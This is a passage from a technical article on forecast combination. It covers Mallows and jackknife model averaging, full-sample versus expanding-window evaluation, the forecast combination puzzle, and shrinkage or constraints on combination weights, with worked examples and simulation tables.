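| Weighting method | Weight on B | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on residuals | 1.00 | 1.400 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 1.154 |
| Inverse MSE, penalised | 0.45 | 1.142 |
| A alone | 0.00 | 1.136 |
| Akaike | 0.02 | 1.132 |
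| Mallows | 0.21 | 1.116 |

These figures assume fixed weights, but in practice the weights vary from sample to sample. The 22.8 in the criterion has a standard deviation of about 7, enough to move B's weight anywhere between zero and 0.40. Even if σ² is known, allowing for this variation raises the expected error of the Mallows combination to about 1.13, which is hardly better than using A alone. The penalty removes the bias towards B, but estimating the weights still adds to the forecast error.

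Hansen proved that the criterion is an unbiased estimate of the combination's expected squared error, apart from a constant. In large samples, the resulting weights do as well as the best possible weights. The proof assumes that the observations are independent, the noise variance is constant and none of the models is exactly right. It also assumes that the predictors have a natural order, so that each model adds predictors to the one before it.

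In simulations with 50 to 1,000 observations, Mallows weights usually had a lower expected error than Akaike weights, and often a lower one than the best single model. BIC-based weights did better when the sample was small and the predictors explained little.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Wan, Zhang and Zou (2010), in *Least squares model averaging by Mallows criterion*, objected to the strict ordering of the models. *Mallows-type model averaging* (2025) studies how the method performs in finite samples with general sets of candidates. Cheng and Hansen (2015), in *Forecasting with factor-augmented regression*, apply the approach to regressions whose predictors are estimates, such as an index that summarises many economic series. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging*, find that when one of the models is exactly right, optimality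 can depend on the size of the penalty and on which weights the method allows.

Time series need a separate argument because observations depend on earlier ones. Hansen showed in 2008 that the criterion remains approximately unbiased for the one-step forecast error if the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time), but he could not prove that the weights are optimal in this setting. According to *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025), Liao and colleagues proved this in 2021 for series that follow an infinite-order autoregression.

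### Jackknife averaging

The Mallows penalty does not account for new predictor values, which raise B's error from 1.40 to 1.69 in a live forecast. The difference disappears in large samples, but it matters with 20 coefficients and 50 observations.

Jackknife averaging, which Hansen and Jeffrey Racine introduced in 2012, deals with this by leaving out one observation at a time, as Wolpert's version of stacking does. It chooses the weights that minimise the combination's squared error over all n predictions. Regressions don't even need refitting. If hₜ is the share of observation t in its own fitted value (the t-th diagonal entry of the matrix H), then

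leave-one-out error = residual / (1 − hₜ).

With independent normal predictors, the average squared leave-one-out errors are 1.15 for A and 1.71 for B, compared with 1.15 and 1.69 for the live forecast. Inverse-MSE weights based on either set of errors give B a weight of 0.40. In this example, leaving out one observation at a time works better than using an expanding window that starts at observation 25, which gave B only 0.30 and produced half as many errors.

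The jackknife needs no estimate of σ², and it works when the noise variance differs between observations. Hansen notes that Mallows weights are not optimal in that case. But the jackknife fits each model on data that include later outcomes, so it can have the same problems as shuffled cross-validation unless the pool contains only well-specified autoregressions.

At horizons longer than one period, the forecaster should also leave out the neighbouring dates, because their errors overlap with the missing one.

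### Why holding data back costs accuracy

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test in 1995 that checks whether one forecast's advantage over another is larger than chance would explain. Researchers then began using it to choose between models, simulating each model's forecasts with an expanding window. Diebold argues against this use in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012; journal version 2015). The test suits forecasts from surveys, markets or proprietary models, where the researcher sees only the forecasts. A researcher who has the models can compare them on the full sample.

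For two nested linear regressions with normal errors, the most powerful test is the classical F-test, which uses residuals from the full sample. Bayesian comparisons also use all the data. Diebold writes that a method that discards some of the data must "pay a price relative to an efficient procedure that uses all data".

When there are many models, Diebold recommends information criteria. Choosing the lowest AIC is the same as multiplying each in-sample MSE by e^(2k/n) and choosing the lowest result. In the example, this gives 1.14 for A and 1.34 for B, again close to the errors on new outcomes. Choosing the model with the smallest expanding-window errors will find the true model in a large enough sample, if the true model is a candidate. BIC has the same property and takes less work. Diebold thinks the true model is never a candidate. The aim is then to find the best approximation, and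 AIC has the stronger theoretical backing for that.

Peter Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, measured the cost for nested regressions. They used the Wald statistic, a standard measure of the evidence that the larger model's extra coefficients differ from zero. In large samples, the difference between the two models' squared expanding-window errors, divided by the noise variance, equals

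Wald statistic on the full sample − Wald statistic on the initial sample + a constant.

The out-of-sample comparison is therefore approximately the evidence from the whole sample minus the contribution of the initial estimation sample. The approximation works well in moderate samples. With 200 observations, the correlation between its two sides ranged from 0.93 to 0.98 across six simulated processes.

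A later first forecast origin leaves less evidence. Moving it from one quarter to three quarters of the way through the sample reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the data. This complicates the earlier advice to start late in order to reduce the bias against complicated models.

### Selecting models with and without bagging

Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, studied how the loss of information affects forecasts. A forecaster has k possible predictors, which allow up to 2ᵏ regressions. The coefficients are so small relative to the sampling noise that even a large sample cannot reliably show which predictors belong. Hirano and Wright compared three ways of choosing a regression:

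- AIC: compare the models on the full sample.
- Out-of-sample: compare their expanding-window errors, starting halfway through the data, then re-estimate the chosen model on everything.
- Split-sample: choose by AIC on the first half of the data, then estimate the coefficients on the second half.

For most coefficient sizes, AIC did best and split-sample selection did worst. If the relationship is stable, the full-sample estimates already contain all the information about the coefficients. Expanding-window errors also depend on the order of the observations, which only adds noise in that case. Rearranging the dates could change which model is selected without changing the evidence about the coefficients.

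Averaging can remove this noise. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, draws many samples from the data with replacement, repeats the selection and estimation procedure on each, and averages the results. The table gives results from Hirano and Wright's supplement for a single possible predictor. The numbers measure the error from choosing and estimating the model, averaged over coefficients up to three or six standard errors from zero. Always keeping the predictor gives an error of 1.00.

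| Selection method | Up to 3 | Up to 3, bagged | Up to 6 | Up to 6, bagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Out-of-sample | 1.52 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Split-sample | 2.08 | 1.16 | 2.43 | 1.40 |

Over the narrower range, bagging moves out-of-sample selection from well behind AIC to first place, but AIC keeps a small lead over the wider range. When there are four or more predictors and only one is useful, bagged split-sample selection beats AIC at every coefficient size, whether or not AIC is also bagged.

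In a 2017 blog post, *on inefficiency of pseudo out of sample*, Diebold welcomed both the explanation of the inefficiency and the finding that bagging can remove much of it. But bagging requires more computation, and Hirano and Wright repeated each procedure 100 times. They also acknowledge that resampling gives up the real-time character of an expanding window. The simple version of bagging draws observations independently, so it needs changing when they depend on one another.

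### Do these results apply to weights?

Diebold writes about testing models, as do Hansen and Timmermann, while Hirano and Wright write mostly about selecting them. A forecaster who learns weights has a different aim. Hansen and Timmermann analyse tests of which model would forecast better if both had their true coefficients. In the example, a powerful enough test would correctly pick B, although A forecasts better with only 50 observations. Hansen and Timmermann recognise that out-of-sample comparisons reflect the effect of estimation error on live forecasts, while conventional full-sample tests do not.

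That objection applies to significance tests more than to penalties. AIC, Mallows weights and the jackknife all use the whole sample to estimate how well a fitted model will predict, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

The loss of information should also matter less for weights than for selection. A little noise can change which model is selected, but it moves an inverse-MSE weight only slightly. Under Hirano and Wright's assumptions, the models' mean squared errors become so similar in large samples that inverse-MSE weights approach equality, however noisy the expanding-window record is. The loss matters more for weights that react strongly to small differences, such as exponential or unrestricted regression weights.

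Hirano and Wright tested exponential weights in an extension of their main analysis. Without bagging, weights based on the full-sample AIC did best for most coefficient sizes, ahead of weights based on out-of-sample errors. With bagging, there was no clear winner. The ranking they found for model selection therefore also holds for exponential weights, and bagging again remedies the weaker performance of the out-of-sample approach.

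Hansen's 2008 simulations compare the two approaches more broadly, using regressions with up to 12 predictors and autoregressions with up to 12 lags, both with 200 observations. The alternatives to whole-sample Mallows weights included equal weights, as well as inverse-MSE and regression weights learned from expanding-window errors. Mallows weights had low forecast errors throughout, and their maximum regret (the largest shortfall against the best method in any setting) was by far the smallest. This is the most direct evidence that whole-sample weights can be better. But the simulations used stable processes, constant noise variance and nested regressions, the conditions the Mallows penalty was designed for.

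### What the penalty cannot cover

Many pools contain forecasts that do not come from such regressions. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, note that the Mallows criterion works only for linear models, where k measures how strongly the outcomes influence their own fitted values. A tree ensemble or neural network has no such simple count. Its parameters can far outnumber the observations, and its effective flexibility also depends on its training time and settings.

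A penalty also cannot distinguish between models that fit the training data perfectly, since they all have the same optimism. It cannot be used to score human forecasters either, because they have no fitted values.

A search over models also makes the penalty too small. Suppose a forecaster has 25 uncorrelated predictors, all useless, and keeps the four that fit best. Four predictors chosen in advance would reduce the sum of squared residuals by 4 on average, in units of the noise variance, while the best four of 25 reduce it by about 14. The Mallows penalty is 8 in both cases, so the selected model appears to beat a model with no predictors by about 6. On new outcomes, it does worse than that model by about 14.

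In a *Comment* on Diebold's paper, Peter Hansen and Timmermann show that such a search is much less likely to produce a misleading result out-of-sample than in-sample. They simulated 50 observations with no predictability and set a threshold that one regression with four predictors has a 5% chance of passing in-sample. To have the same chance out-of-sample, a researcher had to try every set of four from 20 predictors, or 4,845 regressions. With 25 predictors, the best in-sample regression passed more than 70% of the time.

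An expanding window gives full protection only if the forecaster repeats the search at each origin, as with tuning settings. Choosing the first origin after seeing the results is also a search, and Hansen and Timmermann found that it could raise a test's false positive rate from 5% to more than 20%.

The penalty also assumes a stable process. *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break* (Hansen, 2007) derives a different penalty for regressions whose coefficients may have changed at an unknown date, because searching for the date adds another way to fit noise.

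Instability does not necessarily favour out-of-sample errors, however. Hirano and Wright simulated a coefficient that drifted over 100 observations while the forecaster treated it as constant. Out-of-sample selection had errors 2% to 5% lower than AIC, but its advantage was similar when there was no drift and the predictor was useless. As the drift grew, both methods became much less accurate.

### Matching the method to the pool

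Whole-sample weights are better for a short, stable series when the pool consists of linear regressions the forecaster specified in advance. An economist combining autoregressions with one to eight lags on 60 quarters of data gains little by giving up half the errors to fit the weights out of sample. Mallows weights suit one-step forecasts with a roughly constant noise variance. Jackknife weights are safer if the variance changes or the larger models have many parameters relative to the sample size.

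Out-of-sample errors are the better choice when the pool includes surveys, machine-learning models or regressions chosen after a long search. Penalizing only the regressions would not make their errors comparable with a survey's, and a penalty of the wrong size can do more harm than a short record of out-of-sample errors. With several hundred observations, the data lost to early forecast origins also matter much less.

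A forecaster whose pool mixes regressions with other forecasts, such as a survey and a neural network, can use both methods. At each forecast origin, the forecaster combines the regressions with Mallows or jackknife weights, using only the data available at that date, and treats the result as one base forecast. In this example, the forecaster then has to estimate only three weights from the expanding-window forecasts, instead of a separate weight for every regression.

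## The case for equal weights

Weights learned from a short record are noisy, and neither out-of-sample errors nor whole-sample penalties remove that noise. Equal weights avoid it because the forecaster does not estimate them.

Bates and Granger noticed in 1969 that a simple average often beat their estimated optimal weights. Robert Clemen's 1989 review found the same result in a very large number of papers, as Elliott (2011) recounts in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*. James Stock and Mark Watson named the finding the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing weighting schemes for output growth in seven countries. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the schemes that did best often made little or no use of past data. Economists are still proposing ways to overcome the puzzle, as in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026).

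Learning weights from in-sample residuals cannot fully explain the puzzle, because it also appears in surveys, whose errors are out-of-sample by construction. Elliott took 9,015 groups of three forecasters from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey, and learned weights for each group from the first two thirds of its shared record. On the remaining third, equal weights did better than the learned weights in more than half of the groups. Some records covered only 15 quarters, which left ten quarters of errors for estimating two free weights.

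### What a short record costs

As Granger and Ramanathan showed, learning weights that sum to one is a least squares regression. Let eᵢ be the error of base forecast i and u the error of the optimal combination. Then

eₘ = w₁(eₘ − e₁) + … + wₘ₋₁(eₘ − eₘ₋₁) + u.

Every base forecast's error has the same covariance with u, so u is uncorrelated with the differences in brackets, as regression noise should be. The variance of u is V, the optimal error variance. Learning the m − 1 free weights from T past errors therefore adds about V(m − 1)/T to the expected squared error on new data.

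If equal weights have an error variance of Vₑ, the expected advantage of learned weights is therefore

(Vₑ − V) − V(m − 1)/T.

The first term is what the forecaster would gain by knowing the optimal weights, and the second is what the forecaster loses by estimating them. Elliott and Liao describe this as the best case for least squares, since it assumes unbiased forecasts and a constant error covariance matrix.

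In the 40-quarter example, both terms equal 0.167 with the 20 available errors, so learned weights only match equal weights in expected squared error. With 100 errors, or 25 years of quarterly forecasts, learned weights would reduce the expected squared error from 3.50 to 3.37. With ten base forecasts and the same V and possible gain, estimating the weights adds nine times as much error, and learned weights need 180 errors, or 45 years of forecasts, to match equal weights.

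These figures slightly overstate how well the learned weights perform. If the errors are normal and independent across dates, estimating the weights adds exactly V(m − 1)/(T − m) to the expected squared error, which moves the two break-even points to 22 and 190. For one of Elliott and Liao's simulations, with eight forecasts and 100 past errors, the simpler formula gives an expected squared error of 1.471, while the simulation and the exact formula both give 1.480.

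For two forecasts, the choice between equal and learned weights depends on which are closer to the optimum. A combination that puts weight w on forecast A has an error variance of V + D(w − w\*)², where w\* is the optimal weight, V is the error variance at that weight, and D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors. In the example, V is 3.33, D is 6 and w\* is 2/3, so equal weights miss the optimum by 1/6. The standard error of a weight learned from 20 errors is √(3.33/(20 × 6)), which is also 1/6. The learned weight is therefore typically as far from the optimum as equal weights are, but in an unknown direction, while the error in equal weights is fixed and known.

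### When there is little to gain

Noisy weight estimates can produce a worse forecast than a simple average only if the average is already close to optimal. For two forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂², switching from equal to optimal weights reduces the error variance by (σ₁² − σ₂²)²/(4D), where D is the variance of the difference between their errors. This reduction is zero when the forecasts are equally accurate, whatever the correlation between their errors.

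Equal weights do well when the errors are highly correlated and the forecasts are about equally accurate. High correlation alone doesn't favour them. In the earlier case with a covariance of 4.5 instead of 2, where the worse forecast has a negative weight, the possible gain over equal weights rises from 0.167 to 1.00, and learned weights become as accurate as equal weights after about four errors.

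With more than two forecasts, whether equal weights are optimal also depends on the correlations between the errors. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, because each forecast's error then has the same covariance with the error of the simple average. The correlations can still differ. In one of Elliott and Liao's examples with four equally accurate forecasts, each error has the same correlation with two of the others and a different correlation with the third.

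Unpredictable shocks also make weights harder to learn. Such a shock adds the same amount to every variance and covariance of the forecast errors, so it doesn't change the optimal weights or the possible gain. But it raises V, and therefore the error added by estimating the weights. In the 40-quarter example, adding a common shock with a variance of 10 raises the break-even point from 20 errors to 80.

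Elliott and Liao examined GDP forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters to see which covariance matrices are realistic. They tried to remove the common shock by measuring each forecast's deviation from the prediction of a simple autoregression. For every pair of forecasters with at least 40 shared quarters, these deviations were positively correlated, in most cases strongly, and most pairs had similar variances. However, the autoregression only approximates the best possible forecast, and its errors enter every forecaster's deviation, which raises the correlations. Elliott also points out that the variances are similar partly because poor forecasters tend to leave a survey.

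Elliott and Liao then drew random covariance matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. For the vast majority of these matrices, knowing the optimal weights instead of using equal weights would have reduced the squared error by less than 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past errors, estimating the weights raises the squared error by 6%, which exceeds the possible gain for nearly all the matrices. With 200 past errors, the increase falls to 3%, which still exceeds the possible gain for 90% of them.

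The ban on negative weights matters a lot here. The table shows average squared errors from the simulations, with weights learned from 100 past errors.

| Optimal weights | Forecasts | Optimal, if known | Learned | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None negative | 4 | 1.512 | 1.559 | 1.534 |
| None negative | 7 | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 |
| Any sign | 4 | 1.474 | 1.520 | 1.578 |
| Any sign | 7 | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 |

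When the optimal weights can be negative, learned weights comfortably outperform equal weights. The survey data support the assumptions about variances and correlations, but those assumptions do not rule out negative weights. In an earlier version of the argument, Elliott justifies excluding negative weights partly by the good record of simple averages, which makes the argument somewhat circular as an explanation of that record.

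### Where averaging does worst

Elliott and Liao also worked out which covariance matrix is worst for equal weights under these restrictions. In that case, the forecasts fall into two groups. Errors in the first group are uncorrelated with each other. Forecasts in the second group are nearly identical, and their errors are moderately correlated with those in the first. The optimal rule is to drop the second group and take a simple average of the first.

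Suppose there are two distinct forecasts and four near-copies, all with an error variance of 1, excluding the common shock. The average of the two distinct forecasts has a variance of 1/2. In the worst case, its covariance with each near-copy is also 1/2, so moving a little weight to a near-copy would not reduce the variance. The simple average of all six still gives the near-copies two thirds of the weight.

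This led Elliott and Liao to propose subset averaging. The forecaster computes how well the simple average of each possible subset of the forecasts would have performed in the past and uses the average that performed best. The next table gives results for six forecasts and 100 past errors.

| Distinct forecasts | Optimal, if known | Learned | Equal | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 1.500 | 1.578 | 1.687 | 1.525 |
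| 5 of 6 | 1.200 | 1.265 | 1.223 | 1.258 |

Subset averaging recovers most of the possible gain when four of the forecasts are near-copies. When only one forecast should be dropped, searching for it reduces accuracy more than including it does. In the simulations with random matrices and no negative weights, subset averaging usually beat learned weights but lost to the simple average.

A forecaster can often spot forecasts that are nearly identical without estimating anything. For example, four versions of one model with slightly different settings will produce almost the same forecasts. Averaging these into a single base forecast first stops them from dominating the combination.

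With a very large pool, equal weights can perform almost as well as the optimal weights, even if the forecasts differ in accuracy. If the forecasters' individual mistakes have no strong common component, averaging enough forecasts cancels those mistakes and leaves only the unpredictable shock, which no set of weights can remove. Elliott and Liao prove this for pools in which the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of those mistakes stays bounded, meaning that no pattern of shared mistakes keeps growing as forecasters join. As such a pool grows, the possible gain from using optimal weights instead shrinks towards zero, while the number of weights to estimate rises.

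### Noisy weights in simulations

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this kind of estimation error. They used a small simulation, a large-sample approximation to the variance of the learned weight, and a re-examination of one of Stock and Watson's studies. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) summarises their finding as showing that an estimated optimal weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight is.

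*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) closely follows that design. It simulates 31 observations of a series in which each value depends on the previous two, with coefficients φ₁ and φ₂. One base forecast of the last observation uses only the value one period earlier, and the other uses only the value two periods earlier. Both use the true correlations, so the forecaster has to estimate only the weight, from 28 pairs of past errors. The paper repeats the experiment a million times for each pair of coefficients. The table shows the variance of the combined forecast's error in five cases.

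| φ₁, φ₂ | Equal | Inverse variance | Estimated optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.268 |
| 0.5, −0.7 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 0.5, −0.1 | 1.077 | 1.068 | 1.049 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the two coefficients are the same, the forecasts are equally accurate and equal weights are optimal. Estimating the weight then adds 3% to 4% to the variance, which agrees with the 1/28, or 3.6%, from Elliott and Liao's formula. In the third case, the gain from using unequal weights cancels the variance added by estimating them. In the last case, one forecast's error variance is less than half the other's, and estimated optimal weights reduce the variance by 16%.

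Inverse-variance weights, which ignore the covariance, lost almost nothing when equal weights were optimal and achieved most of the gain in the last case. Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to leave out the covariances. The fourth case is an exception, because the covariance provides most of the gain there. In the last case, the better forecast alone would have had a variance of 2.32, so the inverse-variance combination did not improve on it.

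### How random weights can cause bias

The usual formula treats the weights as fixed, although the forecaster estimates them from data. Claeskens and colleagues showed that estimating the weights changes the mean of the combined forecast as well as its variance. For two unbiased forecasts f₁ and f₂ and an estimated weight w on the first, the bias of the combination equals the covariance between w and f₁ − f₂.

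Suppose two forecasts are each right on average. Half the time, the first forecast is one unit above the second and gets a weight of 0.7. The rest of the time, it is one unit below and gets a weight of 0.3. The combination always gives more weight to the higher forecast, so it is 0.2 too high on average. This can happen when the same recent data affect both the weights and the forecasts. If the weights are independent of the new forecasts, the bias disappears and only the extra variance remains.

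The bias was negligible in every simulation that Claeskens and colleagues ran, because their design could not produce any. Reversing the sign of every observation reverses the difference between the forecasts but leaves the estimated weight unchanged. Both versions of the data are equally likely, so the covariance between the weight and the difference is zero. Bias could matter more for series with lopsided shocks, such as sudden price spikes. Including a constant in the combination would absorb it, but would require estimating one more parameter.

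### Tests that cannot detect the difference

A result from Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) seems to contradict all this. In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, they studied the usual two-step procedure, in which the forecaster fits the base models and then learns the weights with the models held fixed. They proved that, to a first approximation in large samples, all the variability in the combination's performance comes from estimating the base models and none from estimating the weights.

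Performance is flat near the best weights, so small errors in the weights have little effect. In the 40-quarter example, missing the optimal weight by 0.1 raises the error variance by 0.06, but missing it by 0.01 raises it by only 0.0006. Errors in the estimated weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their effect on performance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Errors in the base models' coefficients also shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but their effect on performance shrinks no faster than that. The forecaster chose those coefficients to make each model accurate on its own, so small changes in them still change the combination's performance roughly in proportion.

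Zischke and colleagues proved this for forecasts of a whole probability distribution and conjectured that it also holds for single-number forecasts. In their simulations with two models and 500 to 2,000 observations, estimating the weight gave nearly the same results as fixing it at its best value, provided they fitted and judged the forecasts by the same measure.

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to single-number forecasts and to the tests that researchers use to compare combinations. A typical test assumes that equal weights are at least as good as learned weights and rejects this only if the learned weights do clearly better in a test period. The loss from using the wrong weights depends on the square of their distance from the best ones, while the noise in an average loss over T periods is proportional to 1/√T. A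 difference in weights therefore has to be larger than about T^(−1/4) before the test can reliably detect it. Ignoring constants, this threshold is 0.32 with 100 observations and 0.10 with 10,000. They prove that if the difference stays below the threshold as the sample grows, the chance of detecting it falls to zero.

That proof needs a noise estimate that does not shrink to zero as the two combinations become more alike. An estimate based on the differences between their losses would tend to shrink, so the exact threshold may depend on how a researcher estimates the noise.

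In simulations by Frazier and colleagues, the test had little power even against large differences. When the best weight was 0.25, it rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. They also derived a corrected threshold that accounts for the two-step procedure. When the best weights departed slightly from equal, the corrected test rejected equal weights 15% of the time with 1,000 observations and 65% with 5,000, while the standard test did so about 1% of the time at both sizes.

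To fix this, they propose estimating the base models and the weights in one step. They tried this on daily S&P 500 returns, combining two models of changing volatility. They fitted everything on 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and compared the combinations on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019.

| Combination | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Two-step, equal weights | 3.3481 |
| Two-step, learned weights | 3.3459 |
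| One-step | 3.3596 |

The paper labels these as training-period scores, but the learned weights maximise the training score, so they could not have scored lower than equal weights in that period. In the test period, the standard test gave no evidence that learned weights were better than equal weights (p = 0.83), and the one-step combination clearly outperformed both.

One-step estimation needs access to the models, so it cannot be used to combine survey forecasts, and its advantage is a large-sample result. When the models are linear regressions, a weighted sum of two of them can reproduce any regression on all of their predictors, so fitting the weights and coefficients jointly by least squares gives the same forecasts as one big regression. With 50 observations and 20 or more coefficients, this brings back the overfitting that combination was supposed to reduce.

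### How the two explanations fit together

Zischke and colleagues write that their result conflicts with that of Claeskens and colleagues but agrees with Smith and Wallis's. The mathematics is compatible with both. The variance added by estimating the weights, V(m − 1)/T, is proportional to 1/T, so a first-order approximation leaves it out. For a single weight, it is 3.6% of the optimal variance with 28 errors, where it explains a great deal, but only 0.05% with 2,000, where it explains almost nothing.

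Noise from the base models also cannot explain why equal weights would be more accurate on average. Both combinations use the same base forecasts, so when their weights are similar, a badly estimated model harms both by about the same amount. That noise, together with tests with low power, can hide a real advantage of learned weights and so explain why some studies find no significant difference. A consistent advantage for equal weights needs another cause, such as error in estimating the weights.

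Frazier and colleagues go too far in attributing the puzzle entirely to two-step estimation. The simulations by Claeskens and colleagues used the true base-model coefficients, so there was no first step to estimate, and equal weights still did better by 3% to 4% when the forecasts were equally accurate. The two-step explanation is also hard to apply to survey forecasts, because the person combining them fits no base models.

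Estimation noise cannot explain every case either. In the S&P 500 example, the forecaster learned one weight from 3,783 days, which should increase the forecast error by less than 0.03%, according to the formula for squared errors. The learned weight more likely did slightly worse than equal weights because of chance or a change in the best weight after 2004.

Frazier and colleagues also fit the base models and the weights on the same observations, so their theorems do not directly cover weights learned from expanding-window errors. Performance still changes little near the best weights, so the loss in performance from small mistakes in the weights should fall just as quickly. But for a forecaster with ten models and 40 quarterly errors, the mistakes are not small, and Elliott and Liao's formula is the better guide.

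### Improving the average without learning weights

Equal weights do not correct bias. *From Many Models, One* (2025) notes that Elliott and Liao's analysis assumes unbiased forecasts. If one of four forecasts is persistently two units too high and the others are right on average, the simple average of all four is half a unit too high. The forecaster can subtract the average's mean past error, which requires estimating only one number. With an error variance of 3.5 and 20 past errors, estimating that number adds 0.175 to the expected squared error, so the correction lowers the expected squared error overall if the bias is larger than about 0.42.

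*Corrected Forecast Combinations* also corrects the average itself. This correction resembles an older practice called intercept correction, in which a forecaster adds the latest error to the next forecasts. Correcting one average requires less estimation than correcting every base forecast separately.

*The Simulacrum* (2026) learns weights from artificial series instead of the short record of the series being forecast. It generates these series by mixing two standard types of model, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, in random proportions. Because the true proportions are known, a neural network can train on as many examples as needed and then estimate the weights for a new series directly. This avoids the noise of a short record but assumes that real series resemble the simulated mixtures. The two types of model also overlap, so different weights can sometimes describe the same series equally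 well.

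## The case for pulling learned weights towards equal ones

A short record of forecast errors contains some information about the best weights, even when it is too noisy to rely on entirely. Shrinkage uses part of that information. The forecaster learns the weights as usual, then moves each one part of the way towards 1/m:

w = λ/m + (1 − λ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the learned weight and λ is the strength of the pull. Setting λ to zero keeps the learned weights, and setting it to one gives equal weights.

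### How the pull trades bias against variance

Let V be the error variance at the optimal weights, G the extra variance from using equal weights instead, and C the expected squared error that estimating the weights adds. Shrinkage biases the weights towards equality but scales down their noise. If the learned weights are right on average, the expected squared error is

V + λ²G + (1 − λ)²C.

In the 40-quarter example with 20 errors, V is 3.33, and G and C are both 0.167.

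| λ | Added by bias | Added by noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 3.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.094 | 3.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 3.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 3.50 |

Weights halfway between the two sets incur a quarter of each loss instead of the whole of one. In general, the best λ is C/(C + G), which rises with the number of forecasts and falls as the record gets longer. The next table holds V and G fixed and varies the number of forecasts and the length of the record.

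| Forecasts, errors | Equal | Learned | Best λ | Shrunk by best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 20 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 3.42 |
| 2, 100 | 3.50 | 3.37 | 0.17 | 3.36 |
| 10, 20 | 3.50 | 4.83 | 0.90 | 3.48 |

Shrinkage helps most when equal and learned weights are about equally good. When one set is much better, the best λ produces weights close to that set, and the forecaster gains little beyond avoiding the worse one.

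### Leaving out the correlations

Inverse-MSE weights, which ignore the correlations between errors, are a form of shrinkage with a built-in λ. For two unbiased forecasts, setting the covariance σ₁₂ to zero has the same effect as pulling the optimal weights towards equality with

λ = 2σ₁₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

In the example, λ is 4/10, which moves A's weight from 0.67 to 0.60. The pull is stronger when the errors are more correlated, which is often when learned weights are noisiest, but the forecaster cannot adjust its strength. In the earlier case with a covariance of 4.5, λ is 0.9 and A's weight falls from 1.5 to 0.6. The combination then gains only 0.19 over equal weights, out of a possible 1.00.

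### Limits on the weights

A forecaster can also prevent extreme weights by requiring them to be non-negative and to sum to one. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone applied both limits to the weights on forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (2012). They had 63 forecasters but learned the weights from only the latest five years of quarterly data, so ordinary least squares had no unique solution.

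These limits often set many weights to zero. At the best permitted weights, all the forecasts with positive weights have the same error covariance with the combination. Any positive weight on a forecast with a higher covariance would make the combination worse. Only a negative weight could help, so the non-negativity limit sets that forecast's weight to zero. With a covariance of 4.5, for example, the weights of 1.5 and −0.5 become 1 and 0. In a large pool of similar forecasts, sampling noise alone makes many unrestricted weight estimates negative.

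Conflitti and colleagues connect this to the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets some of them to zero. When weights are non-negative and sum to one, their absolute values also sum to one, so the method is a lasso whose strength the forecaster cannot tune. It used between one and six forecasters for GDP growth and between two and five for inflation, and the selection could change from one survey to the next.

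For inflation one year ahead, the mean squared error was 0.77, compared with 0.84 for equal weights, a statistically significant improvement. For GDP growth it was 2.80, compared with 2.76 for equal weights, and the difference was not significant.

*Too similar to combine?* finds that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, conditions that also make the estimated weights very noisy. Removing negative weights reduces that noise, but zero is an arbitrary threshold and a different one can work better. In the European survey, a tuned threshold could improve on equal weights by over a fifth for unemployment, by as much as a fifth for GDP growth and by over a tenth for inflation.

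Zou and colleagues compared the common limits theoretically. The table gives their results for weights learned by regression without a constant, with the forecasts treated as fixed.

| Limit on the weights | Bias | Variance of the combined forecast | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | No upper bound | Almost never |
| Sum to one | Same or higher | No higher than with no limit, but no upper bound | Almost never |
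| Each between 0 and 1 | Same or higher | Bounded, with a bound that grows with m | Possible |
| Both of these | Highest of these four | Bounded, with a lower bound than for 0-to-1 alone | Possible |
| Squares sum to one | Same or higher than with no limit | Same bound as for both | Almost never |

The bias ranking assumes that some weighted sum of the forecasts is right on average. If the sum also needs a constant, only a regression that includes one removes the bias. The variance bounds are worst cases, so they do not show which limit is best for a particular pool.

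The weights in the first four rows are unique if no forecast is an exact weighted sum of the others over the dates used. The last row needs a further condition. With 63 forecasters and 20 quarters, at least one forecast is an exact weighted sum of the others, so different sets of permitted weights could fit the past equally well.

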